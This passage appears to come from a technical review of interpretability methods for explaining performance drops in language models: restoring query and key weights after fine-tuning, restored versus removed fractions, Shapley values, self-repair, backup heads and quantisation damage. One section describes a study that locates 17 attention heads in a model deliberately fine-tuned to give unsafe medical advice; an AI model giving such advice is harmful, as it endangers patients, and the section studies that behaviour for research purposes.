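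### Improvement that is not repair

Some restored models did better than the original. On the hardest test at 64K tokens, HypeNet-2B scored 34.8 percent before fine-tuning, 32.6 percent after it, and 52.8 percent with its old queries and keys put back. Dividing the 20.2-point gain by the 2.2-point drop gives a restored fraction of 918 percent, which is meaningless. The scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 prompts per test. The standard error of the drop would then be about 3 points if the two scores were independent, so there may have been no loss to repair. Of the 20.2 points gained, 18 are an improvement on the original model.

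Fine-tuning seems to have helped retrieval in some ways and harmed it in others. On the same test at 32K tokens, it raised HypeNet-9B's score from 53.0 to 98.2 percent. Restoring a fine-tuned model's old queries and keys can undo some of the harm while keeping such benefits, which would explain how the restored model beats the original. The measured drop is then the harm minus the benefit, so the restored fraction can exceed 100 percent even if some of the harm remains.

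This also makes the 88 percent for HypeNet-2B less certain. At 32K tokens on the same test, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 75.8 to 82.2 percent, and restoring the old weights raised it further to 97.6. Restoring the weights therefore added 15.4 points where there had been no drop. Some of the 34.8 points it added at 128K may be the same kind of improvement.

A better score is poor evidence that the model has returned to its earlier state. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) compares ways of fixing deliberately damaged models, using a scale where 0 is the original weights and 1 is the damaged weights. Retraining with LoRA gave average values between 1.01 and 1.40, so the weights were on average further from the original after the repair than before it, although according to the paper such retraining can improve performance on the task.

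### Restoring queries, keys and values separately

To find out which weights mattered, Zhou and colleagues restored them separately in HypeNet-2B. At 128K tokens, the restored fractions were:

| Weights restored | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 88% | 102% |
| Queries only | 77% | 74% |
| Keys only | 59% | 25% |
| Values only | −30% | 33% |

Restoring both queries and keys worked best. On the second test, the fractions recovered by restoring each alone add up to 136 percent, so their effects overlap and we cannot divide the recovery between them. On the third test, the fractions add up to 99 percent, but the two contributions still may not be separate, since old queries may not work well with new keys, or new queries with old keys.

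The paper concludes that the value weights do not contribute to recovery. This fits the second test, where restoring them made the model worse. But on the third test, restoring them recovered a third of the drop, more than restoring the keys did. Restoring the values may have hurt on the second test because they no longer matched the output weights, which had changed during the same fine-tuning. Restoring the values and output weights together would have been a fairer comparison.

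In another run, the team froze the query and key weights during fine-tuning. HypeNet-2B then scored 76.4 percent on the second test at 128K, compared with 48.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing prevented 71 percent of the drop, which is good evidence that changes to these weights helped cause it. The score was still 11.6 points below the original, so changes to other weights must have done some harm too.

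Freezing also worked less well than restoring the weights afterwards, which gave 83.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the value weights adapt better when training is unrestricted. The gap could also be due to chance variation between training runs, as the paper gives only one score for each.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers caused no comparable loss. HypeNet-9B's score on the second test at 256K rose from 67.2 to 78.4 percent, and restoring its old queries and keys then barely changed the score, to 78.6. This control suggests that restoring old queries and keys doesn't improve retrieval in every fine-tuned model. It also shows that fine-tuning doesn't always damage recall. It is weaker evidence that training on step-by-step reasoning causes the damage, because the two datasets differ in other ways, including their subject matter.

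The second task was a set of 500 mathematics problems. Restoring the queries and keys lowered HypeNet-2B's score from 34.4 to 33.7 percent and HypeNet-9B's from 39.8 to 37.6 percent. Before fine-tuning, the models had scored 4.7 and 17.6 percent, so the restored models kept most of the improvement.

The method did much worse on Mistral-7B, an ordinary transformer. After reasoning training, the model's score on the hardest test at 64K tokens fell from 81.0 to 4.8 percent. Restoring the old queries and keys raised it only to 5.4 percent, which recovered less than 1 percent of the loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weaker long-context representations in the original model, but that model could clearly do the task, since it scored 81.0 percent.

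More likely, they restored too little. In the ordinary transformers they restored only a quarter of the layers, which they chose by disabling attention in one layer at a time and measuring how much retrieval suffered. That ranks layers by how much the model relies on them, not by how much fine-tuning has damaged them. Most of the damage may have been in the layers they left alone, or in other kinds of weights. Restoring every layer's queries and keys would help distinguish these possibilities.

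None of these experiments identifies a lost head. In the hybrid models, each swap changed the queries and keys of every head in every ordinary attention layer. The whole recovery might come from a few heads, or from small changes in all of them. The researchers could narrow this down by restoring one layer at a time, and then single heads within the layers that helped most. They also don't report a reverse swap, so we don't know whether the fine-tuned queries and keys would damage recall in the original model.

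### Seventeen heads and bad medical advice

An exploratory study posted on an online forum in 2026 comes closer to isolating single heads. Its author took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and copied activations from the original model into it. A search over 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward blocks selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

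The author tested the result on 36 medical questions not used in the search. Another language model rated the answers without being told which version had produced them. The fine-tuned model gave 3 safe answers, the original gave 30, and the fine-tuned model with the 17 restored heads gave 27, a restored fraction of 89 percent. Unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1, the same number as for the original.

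The 17 heads probably carried the effects of a change elsewhere in the model, so this result does not mean that fine-tuning damaged them. The author says fine-tuning used LoRA to change only weights in the feed-forward blocks. If so, the heads had the same weights in both models, and copying those weights would have changed nothing.

Swapping in the 17 heads raised the score for safe answers over unsafe ones by 8.0 logits on multiple-choice medical questions, compared with 1.5 for a control set of 17 random components. But it also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set, so some of its effect may have been a general push towards correct answers. The swap did not reduce accuracy on the science questions, which stayed at 100 percent. The comparison of written answers did not include random components.

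Just adding three examples of safe answers to the prompt raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 23. The fine-tuned model could therefore still give good advice, and the heads restored mainly its tendency to do so.

The same procedure had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until the author loosened a limit on how far the search could change the science score. The number of safe answers then rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. The author doubted that the method would work on models fine-tuned without LoRA, though the results with FLoat-7B suggest it might.

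The author also tried to produce the bad advice in the original model with a single direction instead of the 17 heads. They averaged the difference between the two models' internal states and added it to the original model's residual stream. This seemed to work on the multiple-choice questions, where the margin in favour of safe answers fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size only lowered it to 19.9. The written answers barely supported this result. The original model gave 14 safe answers out of 15, compared with 9 after the author added the direction and 12 with the random one. Only 2 answers were unsafe with the added direction, compared with 1 with the random one.

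This failure is evidence that one direction was not enough to install the behaviour, but we can infer little from it about the heads. The matching test would be to copy the fine-tuned model's outputs at the same 17 heads into the original model. The author had not done this, so only the restored fraction is known for the 17 heads, not the removed fraction.

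## One head or many: redundancy and compensation

When heads can replace or depend on each other, the restored and removed fractions may lead to opposite conclusions. In that case, no single number describes how much of the drop one head caused.

Suppose a model uses two heads, P and Q, for a task. Both work in the working checkpoint, neither does in the failing one, and nothing else has changed. The table gives invented scores for two versions, one where the heads are substitutes and either is almost enough by itself, and one where they are partners and each is almost useless without the other.

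| | Substitutes | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both heads | 90 | 90 |
| Score with one head | 88 | 52 |
| Score with neither head | 50 | 50 |
| Restored fraction for one head | 95% | 5% |
| Removed fraction for one head | 5% | 95% |

The drop is 40 points in both cases. When the heads are substitutes, restoring one head, P, to the failing checkpoint recovers 38 points, but removing it from the working checkpoint lowers the score by only 2. When they are partners, restoring P recovers only 2 points, but removing it lowers the score by 38. A researcher who ran only the restoration test would attribute nearly the whole drop to P in the first case and almost none of it in the second. A researcher who ran only the removal test would conclude the opposite, even though both had measured correctly.

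### Measuring the interaction

The gap between the two fractions comes from the interaction between the heads:

I = M(both) − M(P only) − M(Q only) + M(neither)

This difference is −36 for the substitutes and +36 for the partners, and it would be zero if the heads' effects were additive. Dividing it by the drop gives the removed fraction minus the restored fraction, which is −90 percentage points for the substitutes and +90 for the partners.

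The same formula works for real checkpoints if Q stands for everything else that changed between them:

I = M(A) − M(B with c from A) − M(A with c from B) + M(B)

Swapping the component in both directions therefore also measures its interaction with the rest of the model. A negative interaction suggests that other parts of A can make up for its loss, while a positive one suggests that the component depends on something else that B has lost.

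Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that when researchers patch between prompts, the effect of corrupting a component differs from the effect of restoring it by the same kind of term. They ranked the heads of several models by both effects. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.996. For the naming task, the correlation was only 0.509 when the altered prompts used three different names, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15.

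The interaction is small when the swap barely changes the activations, and it is zero when the rest of the model responds linearly to them. So nearby checkpoints should usually give more consistent fractions than distant ones, although the proof is for two prompts in one model, not two sets of weights.

The naming circuit contains real examples of both invented cases. Corrupting a Backup Name Mover has little effect while the Name Movers still work. Restoring a Duplicate Token Head or a Previous Token Head by itself also has almost no effect, because these heads depend on others being active too.

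With three or more heads, every pair, every triple and so on can interact. Adding up the effects of losing each head alone may therefore poorly predict the effect of losing them all together. Ablating more heads doesn't always do more damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 3.68, less than when they ablated only the 26 heads of the naming circuit.

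### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among several contributors, does produce a single number for each head. Imagine putting the lost heads back one at a time and recording how much the score rises at each step. A head's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over orders of [ M(heads before i, and i) − M(heads before i) ]

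With the two substitutes, P adds 38 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. With the partners, it adds 2 points if it comes first and 38 if it comes second, so its value is again 20. Q also gets 20 in both cases. Shapley values always add up to the whole drop, but the restored and removed fractions don't.

But the Shapley value attributes half of the drop to P in both cases, although repairing P would almost fix the model in one case and do almost nothing in the other. Anyone deciding which head to repair needs the two fractions that the Shapley value averages.

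The Shapley value also averages over orders of loss that never happened. Suppose training destroyed P first and Q later. The score would have gone from 90 to 88 to 50 if P and Q were substitutes, and from 90 to 52 to 50 if they were partners. Testing intermediate checkpoints could distinguish these histories, but the Shapley value is the same for both.

The result can also depend on how the researcher divides the model into components. Suppose the score is 90 when P and at least one of two interchangeable heads, Q and R, are working, and 50 otherwise. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of the 40-point drop to P and one sixth each to Q and R. If the researcher counts Q and R as one component, P's share falls to a half, even though the model is the same.

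Computing the value exactly requires a score for every subset of the heads. Four heads have 16 subsets, but a circuit of 26 has about 67 million, so for large circuits researchers would have to estimate the value from a sample of orderings of the heads.

### Overdetermination

Substitutes create a problem that philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would have shattered it. The usual test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. By that test, neither throw broke the bottle, because the other rock would have broken it anyway.

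Ablating one component at a time misses substitutes, because they can produce the behaviour when the ablated component is gone. Mueller recommends also activating normally inactive components to see whether this is enough to produce the behaviour.

When two heads are substitutes, either is enough for the working checkpoint to succeed. Its success is overdetermined, so removing one head has little effect and hides how useful that head is. When the heads are partners, the model needs both, so if both are damaged, the failure is overdetermined. Restoring one head then does almost nothing, even if its loss was what first lowered the score. A low restored fraction is therefore weak evidence that a head's loss was harmless, unless the researcher has also tried restoring the head together with other damaged components.

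Backup heads are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. Similarly, a backup head contributes little while the main head works, but more once the main head is gone. Mueller notes that preemption is easier to find than simultaneous overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the heads they already know about and see which others then begin to matter. In 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He argues that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so researchers can detect each one by itself.

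### Four heads in a small model

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured how much the effect of removing several heads together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on simple stories, some of which contained a codeword that the model later had to recall. Four heads in the first layer attended strongly to the place where the codeword had appeared. The table shows accuracy at training step 4,000 after zeroing different heads:

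| Heads removed | Accuracy | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 | −0.004 |

The falls from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 0.366, only 53 percent of the fall from removing all four together. Removing head 3 alone made almost no difference, so someone looking only at single ablations might have left it out of the circuit. In the control, removing four other heads from the same layer did no harm, so the large combined effect was not just the result of removing a quarter of the layer.

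Xu interprets the result as redundancy, which is probably right, but heads can look redundant when measured by accuracy even if they aren't. Suppose each of four heads adds 1 to the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, and that without them the right answer would trail by 1.5. With all four heads, it leads by 2.5. Removing any one leaves a lead of 1.5 and changes no answers, but removing all four makes every answer wrong. The heads' contributions to the lead are additive, so the apparent interaction comes only from counting right answers. Repeating the calculation with the logit difference would show how much of the interaction remains.

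During training, accuracy on a harder version of the test, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, fell from 0.939 at step 800 to 0.221 at step 4,000. Removing the four heads lowered accuracy on this version by 0.752 at step 800 but by only 0.092 at step 4,000, so they were contributing far less to it, though the model still depended on them for the ordinary version. Other heads had also begun to interfere. Removing the four control heads barely changed accuracy on the harder version at step 800, but raised it from 0.221 to 0.340 at step 4,000. Restoring the original four heads might therefore not have been enough to undo the drop.

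### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a missing one, happens within a single run of the model, unlike relearning, which requires further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They saw this even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

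They also found that late feed-forward blocks lower the score of the token the model currently favours. If an ablation has weakened that token, these blocks may lower its score less than usual, which would offset part of the damage without any other component taking over the lost role.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in models from several families and tested them on the full range of training text. Self-repair occurred throughout, but it usually restored only part of the head's direct effect. It also varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected, leaving the output stronger than before. An average over many prompts can therefore hide serious damage on some of them.

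Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to compensation. One is the normalisation before the logits. If removing a head makes the residual stream 10 percent smaller, normalisation increases every remaining contribution to the logits by about 11 percent. The other is a small set of neurons that perform what they call "Anti-Erasure". These neurons normally counteract the head's output, and do so less when the head is removed.

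Self-repair affects the restoration test as well as the removal test. Suppose a lost head used to add 2.0 to the logit difference, and backups add an extra 1.2 in its absence. If the backups return to their usual level when the head is restored, the logit difference will rise by only 0.8.

### Accounting for the missing logits

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out what happens to the part of a head's lost contribution that never reaches the output. They used the naming task and damaged retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, as the Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. Their accounting is:

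H = D − R − B − N

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H, harm | The fall in the logit difference at the output |
| D, deficit | The fall in the damaged heads' direct contribution |
| R, suppression release | How much less the copy-suppression heads subtract from the logit difference |
| B, backup response | The net rise in the direct contributions of all other heads and feed-forward blocks |
| N, normalisation | The remaining change, due to the final normalisation |

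Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict. When the retrieval heads promote that name less strongly, the copy-suppression heads usually subtract less in response. The terms in the equation add up to the harm by definition, apart from tiny numerical errors. The equation shows where the change occurred but does not by itself establish why a component changed.

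To compare models of different sizes, the team zeroed or weakened enough retrieval heads in each of six Pythia models to cause a deficit of about 0.8 logits. They then tested the models on 2,000 new prompts. The backup response in the table adds together the paper's separate figures for heads and feed-forward blocks:

| Model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup B | Normalisation N | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
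| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

In the three smaller models, the logit difference ended slightly higher than before the damage. In the three larger ones, more than half of the deficit reached the output. On a separate set of prompts, the team estimated that a deficit of 0.5 logits would leave the 410M model about 0.05 logits above its normal value and the 12B model about 0.38 below.

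Gupta and colleagues conclude that repair weakens as models grow. The table supports this overall, but the change looks more like a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. The source of the repair also varied between models. Suppression release accounted for most of it at 410M and almost none at 1B and 1.4B, where the backup response offset the whole deficit. The team tested only one training run at each size, so some of these differences may be specific to those runs. A similar comparison in OPT, another family of models, also found less suppression release in the larger models.

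The release can't exceed the original suppression unless the suppression heads start adding to the logit difference. In the 410M model, copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the logit difference, compared with 0.2 logits in the 12B model. The team suggests that smaller models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and need suppression to correct this. They found this overshoot in the four smaller models, but it disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the other name.

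Net figures can also hide strong responses that cancel out. In the 12B model, the heads outside the damaged and suppression groups contributed a net 0.071 logits of repair. When the team held 34 of the responding heads at their normal outputs to stop them from adjusting, the harm increased by 0.297 logits. The larger model therefore had effective backups, even though the net figure made them look unimportant.

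The harm from a damaged head can also exceed the deficit. When the team prevented both the backups and the suppression heads from adjusting, the harm in the 2.8B model reached 1.770 logits, about twice the deficit. The deficit doesn't include the damaged heads' effects through later components.

### From ablation to compression

Gupta and colleagues repeated the accounting with quantisation, which saves memory by storing each number with fewer bits. They rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410M model to four bits, which allows only 16 values per weight, and left all other weights alone. These heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The rest of the model offset the other 1.16 logits, or 68 percent of the loss.

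The team used deliberately poor rounding settings for this experiment, so the size of the damage isn't typical of a well-compressed model. With better settings, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55 percent in the 410M model to 91 percent in the 12B model, though not steadily across the sizes in between. The team also protected the copy-suppression heads, which ordinary compression also damages, so a normally compressed model may be less able to compensate.

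The result shows that it is unsafe to estimate a drop in performance from a head's lost contribution. Someone who measured only the ten heads would have predicted a drop three times as large as the real one. It is equally unsafe to infer from a small drop that the heads are intact.

The same accounting can describe two training checkpoints, but the backup response would then include everything that training changed in the other components, as well as their immediate reaction to the lost head. To separate the two, a researcher could put the failing checkpoint's version of the head into the working checkpoint and repeat the accounting there. Any further change in the other components between the two checkpoints would come from training or from how the training changes interact with the lost head.

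### Finding backup heads

A backup head may be almost invisible in a healthy model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on any measure that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads S:

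score(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S

The method measures the effect as the size of the change in the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't require a right answer. In the invented example with substitutes, ablating Q lowers performance by 2 points when P is present and by 38 when P is gone. The effect grows by 36 points, which is the size of the interaction between them. With partners, the effect would shrink by 36 points instead. A high score therefore identifies heads that become more important after the loss.

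Gong and colleagues tested this on the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Removing them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Given one known backup and one other head at random, the method ranked the backup higher 94.1 percent of the time. The figure was 66.5 percent for the best method that used only the intact model, and 76.7 percent for the best that used only the model without the Name Movers. Using only that model works less well because it also gives high scores to heads that were already important before the removal.

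The result depended on which heads the team removed. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose 16 whose removal did about as much damage as removing the Name Movers. Removing those sets instead lowered the figure to 40 percent, below chance.

They also checked whether the heads they had found were responsible for the repair. After removing the Name Movers, they fixed the outputs of the eight highest-scoring heads to their values in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the random-head result had a large margin of error. The method had therefore found some heads that matter but weren't among the known backups.

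The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the heads chosen by the method to an incomplete induction circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next strongest induction heads in only five.

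The method needs a list of main heads to remove, which a researcher studying a lost head already has. The researcher could run it on the working checkpoint with the suspected head removed to get a list of possible backups, then check those heads in the failing checkpoint. If they still work there, losing the suspected head should have lowered performance only slightly, and the drop probably has another cause. If they have also weakened, the researcher could next restore the suspected head alone, the backups alone, and then all of them together.

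### Damage spread over many heads

Compression can also damage every head slightly. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded activations rather than weights, reducing the inputs to every linear layer to four bits, usually after a rotation that spreads out unusually large values. With well-chosen settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, but accuracy on factual questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23 percent.

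Perplexity ranked the settings well. In 33 of 34 comparisons within a model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on the factual questions. But perplexity predicted the size of the loss poorly, partly because the models lost mostly rare facts, which matter little for predicting ordinary text. Models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other models knew as one that all of them knew.

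The study also ran a restoration test on three models. It used two tasks made from random tokens. In the induction task, the model had to copy the token that had followed the current one earlier. In the retrieval task, it had to recall which value went with a given key, from a list of 16 pairs. The researchers ranked the heads on 500 examples, then put the heads' full-precision outputs back into the quantised model and tested it on 500 others. They measured the restored fraction using the log-probability of the right answer:

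| Model | Induction: top 12 heads that helped alone | Retrieval: top 12 heads that helped alone | Retrieval: recovery from top 30 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 1 | 74% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 2 | 59% |

For induction, most of the leading heads recovered part of the lost performance when restored individually. For retrieval, almost none did, but restoring 30 heads together (3 to 7 percent of the heads, depending on the model) recovered most of it. Testing only single heads would have wrongly suggested that attention heads had little to do with the retrieval failure.

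Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe the retrieval damage as collective. This could mean that each head needs the others to work, but the results would look much the same if each head had a small independent effect. If restoring 30 heads together recovers 71 percent and their effects add up, the average head recovers 2.4 percent, which a test on 500 examples could easily miss. Comparing the joint recovery with the sum of the recoveries from restoring each of the 30 heads alone would help distinguish these explanations.

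They also restored one head's output only where it entered another particular head. They tested 122 to 130 of these connections in each model. Restoring them never improved retrieval, and in a few cases made it worse. The only single paths that helped ran directly from a head to the logits. A single broken connection between heads is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least among the 12 leading heads.

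The induction result concerns a much smaller loss. In Qwen3-4B, quantisation lowered induction accuracy only from 97.8 to 97.2 percent, while retrieval accuracy fell from 52.4 to 41.6 percent. The log-probabilities were precise enough to detect which heads helped, but the damage that single heads repaired had hardly affected the model's answers.

To test whether rounding damages these heads in particular, the researchers replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size. Restoring the top 30 heads recovered 96 percent of the retrieval loss from the noise in Llama-3.2-3B and 55 percent in Qwen3-1.7B. Retrieval in those two models seems most vulnerable at these heads, whatever the disturbance. The estimate for Qwen3-4B was −8 percent, but very uncertain.

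Another of their controls, making the same change to the undamaged model, would be useful in any restoration study. Doubling the outputs of 30 retrieval heads raised the quantised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42.0 to 54.1 percent, but it also raised the full-precision model's accuracy from 51.9 to 60.9 percent. About three quarters of the improvement was therefore a general boost to retrieval, not a repair of the damage.

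Finally, the researchers kept some of the important heads at eight bits and the rest of the model at four. Protecting the top ten heads recovered between 23 and 34 percent of the lost retrieval accuracy. Protecting the top 30 made no detectable difference on the factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. Damage to these heads explains part of the drop in retrieval, but there is no sign that it explains the lost accuracy on factual questions.

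## Telling a lost head from other causes inside the model

A model can get worse at a task even when the head it used for that task is still intact. The cause may be a change in components that compete with the head, supply its input or use its output, or small changes to many heads at once. The model may also have kept the ability but stopped using it. The table gives a test for each case. A is the working checkpoint and B is the failing one.

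| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The head is lost | Put its old weights into B | Performance recovers, and the head's output in B was weak or wrong |
| A competing mechanism has grown | Ablate the competitor in B | Performance recovers, and the head contributes as much in B as in A |
| The head receives changed inputs | Run B's version of the head on its inputs from A | Its output returns to normal, but restoring its weights does not help |
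| Later layers no longer use the head's output | Restore the later layers' weights in B | Performance recovers, although the head writes the same output in A and B |
| The ability is present but suppressed | Retrain B briefly on the task | The ability returns much faster than in a model that never had it |

Several causes can act together, so a positive result for one doesn't rule out the others. Suppression overlaps with the rest. For example, a competing mechanism may keep the model from using the ability.

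### Heads that favour the wrong answer

A researcher can split the logit difference into the direct contributions that favour the right answer, with total S, and those that oppose it, with total F:

logit difference = S − F

Suppose the logit difference, S − F, falls from 4.0 to 1.0. If support for the right answer (S) fell from 6.0 to 3.0 while opposition to it (F) stayed at 2.0, the model has lost support, perhaps from a head. If S stayed at 6.0 while F rose from 2.0 to 5.0, the helpful components are as strong as before, but others now oppose them more strongly. In that case, the researcher can ablate the components whose opposition grew and check whether performance recovers.

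In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found this kind of competition in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to close the brackets in a line of code such as "print(str(str(123". Their vocabularies have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model must choose the right one. All seven models were always right when the line needed one or two brackets, but the GPT-2 models were always wrong when it needed four.

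Rai and colleagues converted each head's output at the last position into scores for the four tokens and checked whether the right one scored highest. In CodeLlama-7b, one head in layer 30 was right almost every time, however many brackets the line needed, while the full model averaged 96 percent. Most of the other accurate heads were reliable for only one number of brackets. Heads also tended to raise the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. The team concludes that these models have reliable components but fail when unreliable ones outweigh them.

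To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0 to about 100 percent. The boost did little harm to general programming ability. With 20 boosted heads, CodeLlama-7b's score on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, fell from 30.5 to 29.9 percent, a loss of one problem. Llama2-7b's score rose from 11.6 to 17.1 percent, a gain of nine problems.

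The boost shows that the models contained useful information, but not that the unreliable heads caused the errors. Suppose S is 3.0 and F is 4.0, so the model is wrong. Multiplying S by 1.5 raises it to 4.5 and makes the model right, whether the original problem was an unusually small S or an unusually large F. Ablating the unreliable heads would be a more direct test. The boosted heads also need not be the only ones that would work. In Pythia-6.9b, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy on four brackets to about 100 percent.

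The study also looked only at finished models, so it doesn't show that the GPT-2 models could ever close four brackets. But the same method can help explain a drop. Multiplying the suspected head's output in the failing checkpoint should improve performance if the head still writes something useful, but not if it has lost its function altogether. The researcher should boost the head in the working checkpoint too, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu did with their retrieval heads.

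### Why Pythia prefers the wrong name early in training

At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model preferred the right name on only 31.7 percent of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin attribute this dip to two mechanisms developing at different times. Some heads already copy the repeated name to the output by then, but head 8.9, which later lowers that name's score, is still almost inactive.

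The model starts near 50 percent, which is chance, so the dip is not the loss of an earlier ability. Head 8.9 also had no earlier role to lose. It gave the second mention of the repeated name 4.7 percent of its attention at step 512, 2.1 percent at step 1,000 and 0.9 percent at step 2,000, then 84.9 percent at step 3,000, as performance began to recover. The head's inactivity can therefore help explain why the model is worse at step 2,000 than at the end of training, but something else must have pushed the model below chance, towards the wrong name.

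The dip also appears in other runs and with other prompts. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, all fell below chance, to an average of 27.7 percent. With new names and sentence templates, the original model still scored only 34.2 percent at step 2,000.

#### The heads that copy the repeated name

To find the harmful heads, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of the model's 144 heads in turn. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the probability of the right name and its lead over the stronger of two rivals, the repeated name and a third name that wasn't in the prompt. This left 21 heads. They ranked these on a separate set of prompts, then fixed the list before measuring the effect they report.

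For the measurement, they split the remaining names and templates into two non-overlapping groups, one to calculate a replacement output for each head and the other to test the model. The replacement was the head's average output at the last position of prompts in which no name occurred twice. Averaging over many names, in both orders, made the replacement much less likely to insert a particular competing name than an output from a single prompt.

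Replacing the outputs of all 21 heads in this way raised the logit difference by 0.804, with a 95 percent interval from 0.529 to 1.132. The team used the same method to find harmful heads in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, where replacement raised the logit difference by 0.285 and 0.381.

The first stage of the search considered only whether each score went up or down, so a head with no real effect could have passed by chance. To check the whole group, the researchers built 200 control sets from other heads in the same layers, matched to the chosen heads on six properties, including how much they attended to each name and how strongly they wrote to the output. On a new set of prompts, replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.092, while the effects of the control sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. The gap is large, but the chosen set included every head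 that passed the search, so every control head had failed it.

The result was less clear in a 160-million-parameter model that the researchers used because it has checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. Replacing its 12 chosen heads raised the logit difference by 0.319, barely more than the 0.316 from replacing the best control set.

These experiments show that the heads do harm, but a head could favour the repeated name without copying it. To test for copying, the researchers changed only what the 21 heads read at the first mention of the name, replacing it with what they would have read if another name had been there. The repeated name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257, so the heads were copying whichever name appeared there.

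Dahiya and Blondin also found evidence against two simpler explanations. The first is that the model gives a bonus to any name that occurs twice. Two mentions would then raise a name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they raised it by 1.052 less. The second is that a single direction in the residual stream marks the name as repeated and causes the error. The researchers found a direction that distinguished repeated names from new ones, but accuracy fell as they removed more of it, eventually to 23.0 percent, so the direction wasn't causing the error.

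#### The head that had not yet formed

The researchers identified the suppressing head in the finished model by ablating each head and choosing the one whose removal lowered the logit difference most. Transplanting its final weights into the model at step 2,000 closed 35.3 percent of the gap in logit difference and raised accuracy to 68.7 percent. They did the same at the other two model sizes, where a different head does the suppressing.

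As a control, they gave eight randomly chosen heads their own mature weights. The table shows how much of the gap in logit difference each transplant closed:

| Heads given mature weights | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Eight unrelated heads | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |

Mature weights therefore don't help in just any head. The control would have been more demanding if it had included other useful heads, but it left out the 20 with the largest direct contributions to the right name. The researchers also tested only one group of eight heads in each model.

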